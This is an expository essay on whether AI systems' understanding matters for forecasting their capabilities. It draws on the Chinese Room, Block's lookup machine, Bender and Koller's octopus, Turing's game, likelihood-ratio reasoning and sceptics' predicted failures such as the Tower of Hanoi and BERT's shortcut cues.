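# Does it matter for forecasting AI capability whether AI systems understand?

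## What is being asked, and how to tell whether the answer matters

Large language models are computer programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Philosophers were arguing about whether a machine could understand anything long before these programs existed. The most famous argument is the Chinese Room, John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but produces apt Chinese replies by following a book of instructions. In the 2020s the debate extended to forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do. Understanding-based sceptics argue that AI systems lack understanding and will therefore run into limits. Scaling proponents expect the systems to keep becoming more capable with more computing power, data and training. They cite scaling laws, which are fitted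 formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size and its amount of training data. The indifference view holds that whether AI systems understand makes no difference to any forecast.

The Computer History Museum in California held *The Great Chatbot Debate* (2025) on the question "Do LLMs Really Understand?". According to the museum's account, *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), the speakers were Emily Bender, a linguist who with her co-authors established the phrase "stochastic parrot" for language models, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, lead author of a paper that credited such models with "sparks" of general intelligence. Someone could answer yes or no to that question and still have no idea what to expect of next year's models.

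### One proof, two observers

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof a day later with several checking programs.

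Suppose two colleagues, Nora and Tom, watched the work from beginning to end. Nora says that Claude understands number theory. Tom says that it only arranges symbols until the checker accepts them. Tom can point out that nobody has a readable explanation of the argument. Landymore (2026) writes in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that mathematicians are struggling to follow the code, and Alpöge chose not to release a paper in ordinary language. Both Nora and Tom accept the proof as correct. What, then, should Nora expect to see that Tom should not?

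Commentators disagreed about what Claude and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis implies for AI in other fields. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but doubted that the method would carry over to biology, business or robotics, because it relied on formal checking, which is straightforward in mathematics and hard to achieve elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, as arguing that the methods should generalise to anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Neither Marcus nor Yudkowsky mentions understanding in his argument. Both expect the methods to work where people can check the results, and they seem to differ mainly on how much people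 can check.

A forecast here attaches a probability to an outcome that anyone can verify by a stated date. A crux is a question whose answer would move two sides' forecasts towards each other. One crux for Marcus and Yudkowsky seems to be how much of AI research a machine can score automatically. Whether Claude understands number theory may or may not be a crux for Nora and Tom.

Both pairs are forecasting capability, meaning what a system can reliably do under stated conditions, whatever goes on inside it. Those conditions need to be specific. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a trained model alone, the same model with tools, and a larger system that includes a person. For the Riemann proof, Claude used Lean and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and Alpöge guided the work for months. Marcus thinks Claude could not have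 done it without Alpöge. If a forecast about "AI proving theorems" doesn't specify the person's role, people will disagree about whether it came true.

### Felt, semantic and functional understanding

"Understanding" has at least three senses in this dispute. Felt understanding is the conscious experience of grasping something, such as when a proof suddenly makes sense. Semantic understanding is having words that refer to things in the world, and not only to other words. Functional understanding is having an internal model of a subject that gives right answers when circumstances change. In people, the three usually occur together, which is why one word covers them all, but one can occur without the others.

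In dreams, people can feel that they understand something without having any of the other kinds of understanding. A dreamer can feel certain that a string of nonsense syllables explains the universe, then wake to find that the syllables don't mean anything or answer any question.

Semantic understanding is harder to isolate, because philosophers disagree about what makes a word refer. On one account, which Chen and colleagues describe, a word refers through the history of its use. "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because a chain of speakers leads back to him. Their machine example is an image classifier that labels certain photographs "class 949". People trained it on pictures of strawberries, so on the historical account its label refers, in a minimal sense, to strawberries. The classifier presumably feels nothing, and it has no knowledge of what happens to a strawberry left in the sun. Philosophers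 who think reference requires contact through the senses, or an intention to communicate, would say the label doesn't refer at all.

The same paper illustrates functional understanding with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of measurements. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. On a test made up largely of times in the table, LOOK-UP scores 83 per cent and EQUATION only 76, because the formula ignores air resistance, which affected the measurements. An imaginary Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, while a Dr Decode prefers EQUATION for its internal structure. They agree on every fact about the two programs. For a time missing from the table, such as 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns about 31 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing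 useful. EQUATION has a little functional understanding, though no feeling accompanies it and its "d" arguably means distance only to the people who read it.

So the higher-scoring program's score was the less reliable predictor of performance on new inputs. Functional understanding clearly matters for forecasts because it concerns what happens when the questions change, and forecasts of AI capability are largely about questions that nobody has yet given a machine.

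An older example from language models shows the same pattern. In a standard psychological test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the right answer is that this person will expect chocolate inside. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, recount how Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 (2022) often passed the original test and failed this variant. Researchers later found that many such errors disappeared when they spelled out what a transparent bag lets people see. The models' errors therefore came at least partly from what they failed to grasp about transparent bags, and less from how they reasoned about beliefs. Functional understanding is always of a particular subject, and a system can understand some subjects but not others.

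The bag example also suggests how the senses of understanding might connect. Keller and Eisenmann attribute the models' errors to their having learned about the world only through language, without ever seeing a transparent bag. A sceptic could similarly argue that a system without semantic understanding will lack functional understanding, and will therefore fail tests. Either step could turn out to be false. An argument that starts from missing felt understanding has more to establish, because it needs some reason to think that a system without experience will also answer worse.

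### The squirrel and the practical difference

In *What Pragmatism Means* (1907), William James describes a camping party's argument about a squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man runs round the tree to see it, but the squirrel moves just as fast and keeps the trunk between them. The campers agreed about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment, but disagreed about whether the man went round the squirrel. James replied that it depends on what "going round" means. If it means passing from the north of the squirrel to the east, the south and the west, the man does go round it. If it means being first in front of the squirrel, then at its right, behind it and at its left, he does not, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him throughout.

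James concluded from this that we should ask of any dispute what practical difference it would make if one side were right. If nobody can trace a difference, "all dispute is idle". He cited the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who asked his students how the world would differ if one alternative or the other were true. Ostwald's example was a controversy over whether certain compounds had a hydrogen atom oscillating inside them or were unstable mixtures of two substances. He held that no experiment could distinguish the two views, and compared the parties to people arguing over whether a "brownie" or an "elf" makes dough rise.

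The test for forecasting is narrower than James's. A dispute is idle for forecasting when both sides expect the same observations, though it may matter a great deal in other ways. If Claude had felt something when it finished the proof, people might owe it moral consideration, but nobody would need to change their estimate of its next test score. Chen and colleagues point out that whether people accept an AI therapist could depend on what they think it understands. That judgement affects how widely people use the system without changing what it can do.

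Ostwald's version also has a weakness that carries over to AI. The claim that no experiment could ever separate two views covers future experiments too, so a new instrument can show it to be false. Nora and Tom may agree about every test they can think of today but disagree about one invented next year.

### Banning the word

A second test, the method of elimination, comes from David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011). It checks whether a dispute is verbal, meaning that it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. The parties stop using the suspect term and look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about. That disagreement must not itself be verbal, and it must be part of the original dispute. The original dispute was substantive if they find such a sentence and verbal if they don't, with one exception that matters here.

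In one of his examples, people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he stabbed his former wife. But in another, people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet will struggle to say what they still disagree about if they can't use the word "planet".

Suppose Nora and Tom can't use the word "understand" or near-synonyms such as "grasp" and "comprehend". Tom first says that nothing conscious produced the proof. Nora never thought otherwise, so they no longer need to argue about felt experience. Tom then says that Claude's words connect only to other words, and Nora replies that they connect to the world through the people who wrote the training text. Tom accepts that history but denies that it amounts to reference, so they have to ban "reference" too and try again. They will probably find that they agree about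 how Claude was built. On his third attempt, Tom says that if someone changes one assumption in a theorem Claude has proved, Claude will usually carry on as though nothing had changed. Nora thinks it will usually notice. They can settle this disagreement with a test, and they can agree in advance on the theorems, the model and the date.

Chalmers offers a way to check whether this was what they were arguing about all along. Suppose that Nora and Tom came to agree on the new sentence. Would they then, if reasonable, agree on the old one? If Claude notices the altered assumption nearly every time and Tom still says that it understands nothing, his prediction was never part of his claim about understanding. He had one view about Claude's reliability and another about the word "understand", and either could be wrong without the other being wrong. Many real disputes are partly about words and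 partly about facts, and the method is most useful for separating the two.

The exception is a term for a concept so basic that no other words can express it. Banning such a term may leave people with a real disagreement and no way to state it. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare. Conscious experience is a plausible candidate, and if it is one, a dispute about felt understanding could be factual and still make no difference to forecasting. Chalmers gives a simpler example of a dispute that is pointless but not verbal, over whether the number of odd digits among the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits of pi is odd or even. The question has an answer, but nothing anyone expects to observe depends on it.

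### How much a test result should count

When two hypotheses do give different predictions, the likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should count between them. It is the probability of the observation on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other. Suppose that a system with functional understanding of some subject has a probability of 0.6 of passing a certain test by the end of next year, and that a system without it has a probability of 0.1. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. The rule for changing one's mind is

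odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio,

so a pass multiplies the odds in favour of functional understanding by 6. A failure has the ratio 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, and cuts the odds by rather more than half. If both probabilities were 0.6 the ratio would be 1, and a pass would change nothing.

Suppose Nora is initially 80 per cent confident that Claude has functional understanding of the subject, and Tom is 10 per cent confident. Both accept that the probability of the result is 0.6 if Claude has this understanding and 0.1 if it doesn't. Each can then forecast the result by weighting those probabilities by their own confidence. Tom's forecast is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15.

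| | Belief beforehand | Forecast of a pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 80% | 50% | 96% | 64% |
| Tom | 10% | 15% | 40% | 5% |

Their disagreement about understanding makes their forecasts differ by 35 percentage points. If they had accepted 0.6 in both cases, each would forecast 60 per cent, however much they disagreed about understanding.

The figures mean something only if people commit to them before seeing the result. If Tom says 0.1 beforehand and, after a pass, explains that a system without understanding was always likely to manage it, he has changed his figure to 0.6 and avoided learning from the result. Such a revision is sometimes right. Keller and Eisenmann note that psychological tests like the popcorn one had probably appeared in GPT-4's training data, so the model could have passed from memory. That raises the probability of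 a pass without understanding and moves the ratio towards 1. One researcher responded by having an assistant write forty new tests, which makes memory a less likely explanation for a pass and so makes a pass more informative.

### Forecasts that are true by definition

If we define understanding as success, it will trivially predict success. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, openly come close to defining it this way. They define a subject as a set of questions, some likelier to come up than others. A system understands the subject if its average score reaches a passing grade, for instance 0.7 out of 1, and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer, meaning one that scores 0. The second condition is strict, because to have a 95 per cent chance of getting through 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, a system can give one only about once in 2,000 questions.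 Leyton-Brown and Shoham defend the definition by citing Charles Peirce, who held that our idea of a thing's practical effects is our whole idea of the thing.

This definition is useful for testing, because examiners can ask only a sample of the questions and can use the definition to reason from the sample to the rest. But the forecast that a system which understands arithmetic will meet the standard on arithmetic questions is true by definition, so it gives no information about any system. The definition also doesn't cover questions outside the chosen set, where a forecaster most needs help.

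Sceptics can make the same mistake. Someone who counts every failure as proof that a system lacks understanding, and every success as mere pattern-matching, has defined understanding as whatever machines don't have. No result could count against this view, so it can't be used to forecast what AI systems will be able to do.

A forecaster can avoid this problem by separating what understanding is from what counts as evidence of it, a distinction that Chen and colleagues press throughout. The forecaster needs evidence of understanding that doesn't include the result being predicted. They can inspect a system's internal workings, or see how it performs when the problems change, and then predict its score on a different test. In the falling-objects example, someone who inspected the two programs could have predicted which would fail at 2.5 seconds, and that prediction could have been wrong.

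### What a view implies and what its holders predict

People's forecasts don't always match what their hypotheses about understanding imply. Tom might believe that Claude lacks felt understanding, a view with no clear consequence for test scores, and still forecast slow progress because he distrusts company announcements or expects investment to fall sharply. Another sceptic might think that missing functional understanding should cause failures, yet forecast the same scores as Nora because AI systems have beaten so many earlier benchmarks. A gap between the forecasts of sceptics and scaling proponents is therefore only weak evidence that their disagreement about understanding is the cause. Matching forecasts wouldn't prove that the dispute is irrelevant either, since people don't always work out what their own views imply.

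## The view that understanding makes no difference to capability

The indifference view is older than any of the systems it now applies to. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?", but called it "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a question about a party game. In the game, an interrogator types questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

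Turing still forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. He based this on the storage and labour required. He guessed that the game needed about 10⁹ binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day himself, so sixty people working at that rate for fifty years could just about finish the job (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is roughly 1.1 billion). Someone could accept every figure in this estimate and still believe that no machine could ever think.

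The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra was more dismissive of the question. In a talk titled *The threats to computing science*, Dijkstra (1984) said that whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". A navy needs to know how fast and how deep a submarine can go, and neither depends on whether we call its movement swimming. Much of the talk mocks the belief that machines can do whatever people do, better and more cheaply. Dijkstra and Turing therefore had very different hopes for computers, though both set the question of thinking aside. The indifference view removes one possible reason for a forecast but doesn't supply a forecast itself.

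### Perfect answers by stipulation

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. These programs could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't include that detail.

Searle imagined doing a program's job by hand in Chinese, which he couldn't read. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, going by their shapes alone. Unknown to him, one batch is a story and another is a list of questions about it. Searle supposes the programmers get so good at writing rules, and he gets so good at following them, that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's, though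 he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle drew no conclusion from the Chinese Room about how well AI systems can perform. He assumed a rulebook that produces perfect answers, so a real machine's successes or failures don't affect his argument. He wrote that a system can have human capacities in some area without understanding anything, and gave his desk adding machine as an example. When critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, he replied that the robot might walk about and hammer nails and still understand nothing. Citing the Chinese Room as a reason to expect AI systems to stall therefore goes beyond what Searle argued. But the thought experiment is also no evidence that anyone could write such a rulebook, because Searle assumed one.

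The man in the room lacks semantic understanding. Searle's term is "intentionality", the property a thought has of being about something, such as hamburgers. The 1980 paper mentions consciousness only in passing, though Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* points out that by 2010 Searle was describing the argument as one about "consciousness or intentionality".

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarised an October 2020 workshop on GPT-3, then the largest publicly disclosed dense language model. Some participants suggested that whether GPT-3 understood language might be irrelevant to how well it did tasks. One example, a real case close to Searle's imaginary one, was a person who had won the French Scrabble championships without speaking French. The champion presumably couldn't say what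 most of the winning words meant, but had an excellent functional understanding of Scrabble.

Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, made the stipulation stronger and aimed it at felt understanding. Their imaginary chatbot Z performs only mathematical operations on its input and apparently experiences nothing. It excels on every language benchmark that exists and on any test that anyone will ever devise. Does Z understand? Goldstein and Stanovsky suggest that readers who answer yes are judging by performance, while readers who answer no think that understanding requires consciousness. Both groups expect exactly the same scores from Z. (Goldstein and Stanovsky call expert-level performance itself "functional understanding", whether or not an internal model lies behind it.)

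### From "can" to "makes no difference"

None of these authors sets out the argument for indifference in full, but together they suggest one with two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system's capability depends only on what it puts out in response to what people put in.
2. The same outputs can come from a system that understands and from one that doesn't.
3. So knowing whether a system understands adds nothing to a forecast of its capability.

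The first premise is close to true by the definition of "capability", and the second is plausible for at least some kinds of understanding. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because showing that capability can occur without understanding doesn't show how often it does. A burst pipe can wet a street without rain, but knowing whether it has rained still helps someone guess whether the street is wet.

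Premise 2 implies only that a system can perform well without understanding. The conclusion requires that a pass be equally probable with or without understanding, given everything the forecaster already knows, such as past scores and the amount of training. In other words, the likelihood ratio must be 1. This is true in Searle's room and in Z's case because a pass is certain by stipulation, with or without understanding. A forecaster can't stipulate that a real system will pass next year's tests, because that is what they are trying to predict.

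### The machine that looks everything up

Whether a system is equally likely to pass with or without understanding depends on how it might give good answers without understanding. The simplest way would be to store them all. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which at least one party's remarks are sensible. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin A, B, C, and so on. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since its programmers thought of any clever pun it makes.

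How big would the list be? With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each position in a 20-word string can hold any of 10,000 words, so the number of strings is

10,000²⁰ = (10⁴)²⁰ = 10⁸⁰.

That is about the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe, and each entry would need more than one atom.

Most of those strings are gibberish, so the figure overstates the difficulty. Block cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A table with one reply to each of those would fill 200 petabytes at 200 bytes an entry, which a large data centre could hold. But a sensible reply depends on the conversation so far, and a table covering whole conversations is impossible. Two remarks from the interrogator already give 10³⁰ cases. Block allowed 100 sentences for an hour's test, which makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰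 = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He pointed out that a branching tree, with one prepared reply to each remark, would avoid much duplication. If the interrogator types half of the sentences, the tree still ends with 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

Block knew that nobody could build the basic machine out of ordinary matter. But he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and one logically possible counterexample is enough to defeat a definition. Forecasters, however, care about the systems that people might build.

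Goldstein and Stanovsky rule out lookup tables for a different reason, which is that language allows infinitely many texts, so any finite table must fail on some of them. Block had already answered a version of this argument. No human could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years, so a fair test must have some maximum length. A large enough table would cover every test up to that length, so the better objection is how large the table would have to be.

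### What has to fit inside a real system

A real system has far less storage than the table needs, so it must compress. jacktlab's *Efficient parrots need "understanding"* applies this to a small version of Llama 3, Meta's language model. It has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is 1,875 tokens for every parameter. If each parameter takes 16 bits, the model has less than a hundredth of a bit of storage per token. It can't have memorised more than a small fraction of its training text, and people constantly ask it things that were never in that text.

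The essay borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A wire connects two boxes. Pressing one button on the first box always makes the second box flash red, and pressing the other always makes it flash green. Each press sends a string of 10,000 bits, and the strings keep changing. Scientists can trace every switch a given string flips, but they can't find what the red strings have in common. The solution is that both boxes contain databases of facts. One button sends a sentence that is true according to the first database, and the other sends a false one. The second box checks the sentence against its own database.

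jacktlab then imagines someone who builds a much smaller device, with thousands of circuits where the original had millions, that predicts the colour for new strings and is nearly always right. It could be a fluke. It is far more likely that the device contains some version of the rule. By the same reasoning, a language model that is much too small to store its answers but still deals well with new questions probably has some internal structure that matches the subject, which is what functional understanding requires. The argument needs no assumption about what the model feels, and jacktlab expressly disclaims one.

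The essay concedes that a model might succeed through "merely statistical factors", and this is a bigger concession than it looks, because shortcuts compress too. The multiplication method that children learn at school replaces a table of 81 million products of four-digit numbers with a few lines of instructions. So does a cruder method, which is to round both numbers to get the approximate size of the answer, then multiply their last digits to get its last digit. For 4,317 × 2,846, this gives about 12 million, ending in 2, while the exact answer is 12,286,182. The shortcut gets full marks, as the school method does, on a multiple-choice test whose wrong options are all the wrong size or end in the wrong digit, but it gets almost none on a test that asks for the whole number.

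Block suggested a compromise that combined a fairly small tree of stored conversations with the kind of tricks Joseph Weizenbaum used in his 1966 program ELIZA. ELIZA looked for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It was good at fooling people in short conversations, but it rarely fooled people for long if they had set out to explore what it could do. Block thought a hybrid might do as well as most people, since people in long tests get bored and misread things. So the arithmetic rules out the complete table, but researchers have to experiment on real models to find out how much of their success comes from shortcuts.

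### The same score and a different forecast

Capability depends on how a system would respond to every input that might come up, but a forecaster has seen only its responses so far. Turing gave an example of how little those responses can reveal. He wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to an untried number. A million recorded replies would cover only one in ten billion of the 10¹⁶ possible inputs. Someone who could read the program, however, could work out any reply in advance.

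Block makes the same point about a person with a chess example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, copies the reply back onto the first, and continues this way until the games end. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones always scores one point from the two games, through either a win and a loss or two draws. His results put him level with the grandmasters, but anyone who knows his method would expect him to lose to either of them alone.

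A defender of the indifference view can reply that scores are a good guide as long as the test resembles the system's future tasks. Suppose a system gets 900 out of 1,000 new questions right, and its future questions will come from the same source. Its long-run success rate is then very probably within about two percentage points of 90 per cent, whether or not it understands. Jones's record is likewise an excellent guide to his next pair of games against two grandmasters. This reply seems right, and it covers a lot of routine forecasting, but it doesn't help when the source of the questions changes, such as when a company gives a system a new job or researchers write a harder benchmark.

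The defender might then ask for more varied tests, like those Turing described. He compared his game to the oral examinations that teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". His imaginary examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet, and the respondent says it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the respondent says nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing dismissed the question of whether machines think, but he wanted examiners to vary their questions and see whether the answers held up, which is a test of functional understanding.

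### Feeling, reference and internal models

The indifference view is most convincing about felt understanding. Turing accepted that consciousness is mysterious but didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question. Block imagined a computer that stores a description of every neuron in someone's brain and calculates what that person would type. It would answer even new questions as the person would, so it would have the same functional understanding, but Block doubted that it would think or feel anything. The main objection, which Goldstein and Stanovsky consider, is that consciousness may be necessary for some of what people do. If so, a machine without consciousness would fail at some task, and once a sceptic names the task, people can test machines on it without settling whether they feel anything.

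Whether semantic understanding matters for capability depends largely on what the term includes. Nonzero argues that language models do have semantics, because they place each word in a space with thousands of dimensions, where words with similar meanings are close together. The essay illustrates this with two dimensions, deadliness and speed, placing a rattlesnake at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). Models that also process images can connect the word "apple" to an apple in front of a camera. If this is semantic understanding, it is part of how the model arrives at its answers, so forecasters should take an interest in it.

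Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (2026), agrees that Searle's fixed rulebook is a poor picture of systems that learn, but warns that a system can track the structure of something without grasping it, as a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat. Searle would presumably say the same about the camera, as he did about the robot. But if reference requires something beyond this structure and these connections, it is hard to see how lacking it could change a model's answers. Removing a model's camera would change what it can do, but persuading everyone that its words don't refer to anything would not.

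The view is weakest when applied to functional understanding. At the GPT-3 workshop, some participants connected understanding with getting rare but important cases right, resisting examples that confuse machines but not people, and knowing what causes what. Any of these would affect how a system performs on new inputs. For example, if a system multiplies by rounding and matching last digits, we can expect it to make mistakes when asked for the exact product.

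## The view that missing understanding predicts specific failures

Sceptics who argue that language models lack understanding hope to predict the models' failures from that lack, just as one can predict where the multiplication shortcut will fail. It is harder to work out a large model's method from its parameters, so these sceptics reason from how companies train the models or from mistakes the models have already made.

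Sceptics make three kinds of claim, and only the first two bear on capability. A ceiling claim is that a type of system will never reach some level of performance, however much computing power and data it gets. A persistent-error claim is that the system will keep making occasional mistakes that someone with understanding wouldn't make, even if its average scores keep rising. A meaning claim, such as Searle's conclusion about the Chinese Room, is that the system's words refer to nothing, or that nothing in it grasps them, and it implies no limit on performance.

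Persistent errors matter a great deal in long tasks. If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the work, its chance of finishing a 100-step task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent a step, the chance is about 90 per cent. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the last few errors will go away.

### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who talk through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

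Whether O can pass for B depends on the topic. Small talk is easy, because the replies only have to be coherent. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, O doesn't know what a coconut is. But B used to answer similarly worded messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller gave the same plea to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

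They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate by it. That intention concerns something outside language. Understanding is getting from e to i. On their view, text contains expressions but not intentions, so training on more text doesn't help a model understand. Their clearest example is a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any program's inputs and outputs, and then asked to run a program. They admit that this test is "patently unfair", and their point is that the training data never included what the test requires.

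Searle assumed that his rulebook gave perfect answers. Bender and Koller deny that anyone could get such a rulebook from text alone, and say that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, takes them to hold that harder questions would necessarily expose the octopus. So the octopus argument, unlike the Chinese Room, implies a limit on what such a system can do.

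Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, although Bender and Koller predicted that O, the octopus in their thought experiment, could not. One possible reason is that O had much less to learn from than a language model does. O saw only two people's messages, while an octopus that had read every survival manual could say a good deal about bears without having met one. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends a general version of this reply, that statistical regularities in text can encode implicit grounding, meaning a connection between words and the world. If so, text contains some of the information that Bender and Koller thought it lacked.

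The other possible reason is that current chatbots don't learn from text alone. Bender and Koller exempted systems whose training includes more than form, such as photographs or a record of whether a conversation achieved its purpose. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub contains unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner equipped to interpret those tests would have partial grounding. Developers now train leading models on images too, and train them to program by running their code and rewarding code that works. The 2020 argument doesn't imply that such models will fail, so their performance isn't evidence for or against it.

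The emergency is also a loosely defined test. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) notes that the thought experiment places no specific conditions on the two speakers and has drawbacks similar to those of Turing's game. If O had helped A survive the bear, A could always have asked something harder. A forecaster would need to know how many emergencies O has to handle, and how difficult they must be, before Bender and Koller would concede.

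### What nobody writes down

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks machines can learn to understand the world, but not from text. In 2022 he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, even if it were trained until "the heat death of the universe". Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) quote the passage in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* as typical of one side of the debate.

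In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave a reason to expect such a ceiling. To follow the sentence "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going slower", a reader must know that vehicles are objects, that they can pass one another and that people drive them for their own purposes. People rarely write such facts down because everyone already knows them. Mitchell concluded that a machine exposed only to language can't come to understand the world, and suggested starting with what babies know about space, time and objects.

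LeCun offered a more exact example in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, and said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Later language models answered questions of this kind correctly, so he was wrong about the example. A defender of his view can still say that describing a pushed table is much easier than controlling a robot to push one, and that a lack of sensory experience will show in controlling the robot.

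That defence narrows the claim to physical skills, which people can test. The original claim about language-only systems has become hard to test, since the most capable models also learn from images. LeCun still seems to favour the same remedy. In late 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company developing AI with world models, which are internal representations of how the parts of a domain fit together and change.

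### Correlations and causes

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has for years blamed the failures of language models on their lack of explicit world models. On his account they learn which words tend to go together, and this isn't the same as keeping track of what is true in a situation. If he is right, they should produce fluent nonsense and lose track of long procedures, even simple ones.

His example in Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves,

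T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight discs takes at least 255 moves to solve. Marcus wrote that systems unable to solve it were not going to "solve physics". He added that OpenAI's model o3 made things up more often than attentive people do.

The formula suggests why the puzzle might distinguish a rule from a set of correlations. The rule is equally short for three discs and for eight, but the list of moves grows from 7 to 255. A system that has the rule and can keep its place should do nearly as well with eight discs as with three. But knowing the rule doesn't guarantee keeping one's place. People who know it perfectly well also slip somewhere in 255 moves, while a model allowed to write and run a short program can get every move right. Anyone who counts a failure as evidence of a missing world model first needs to say whether the system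 may use tools and how often a person who knows the rule would fail.

Mitchell and Krakauer make a similar argument but are less confident than Marcus about the outcome. They count brittleness among the "key indicators" that AI systems lack understanding. A brittle system fails on small or unusual changes to a problem it otherwise solves. In their view, people understand through concepts, which are compact mental models of cause and effect that let them work out what would happen if something were different. A system that has learned only correlations should do well only while those correlations hold.

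Proponents of this view illustrate it with BERT, a language model from 2018. In one test, BERT had to choose which of two statements was consistent with an argument. One argument said that felons should be allowed to vote, and that someone who stole a car at 17 should not be barred from full citizenship for life. The statements were that grand theft auto is a felony and that it isn't. BERT scored almost as well as people. Researchers found that the presence of words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer, whatever the argument said. When they changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing. Anyone who suspected that BERT was relying on such words could have forecast the fall.

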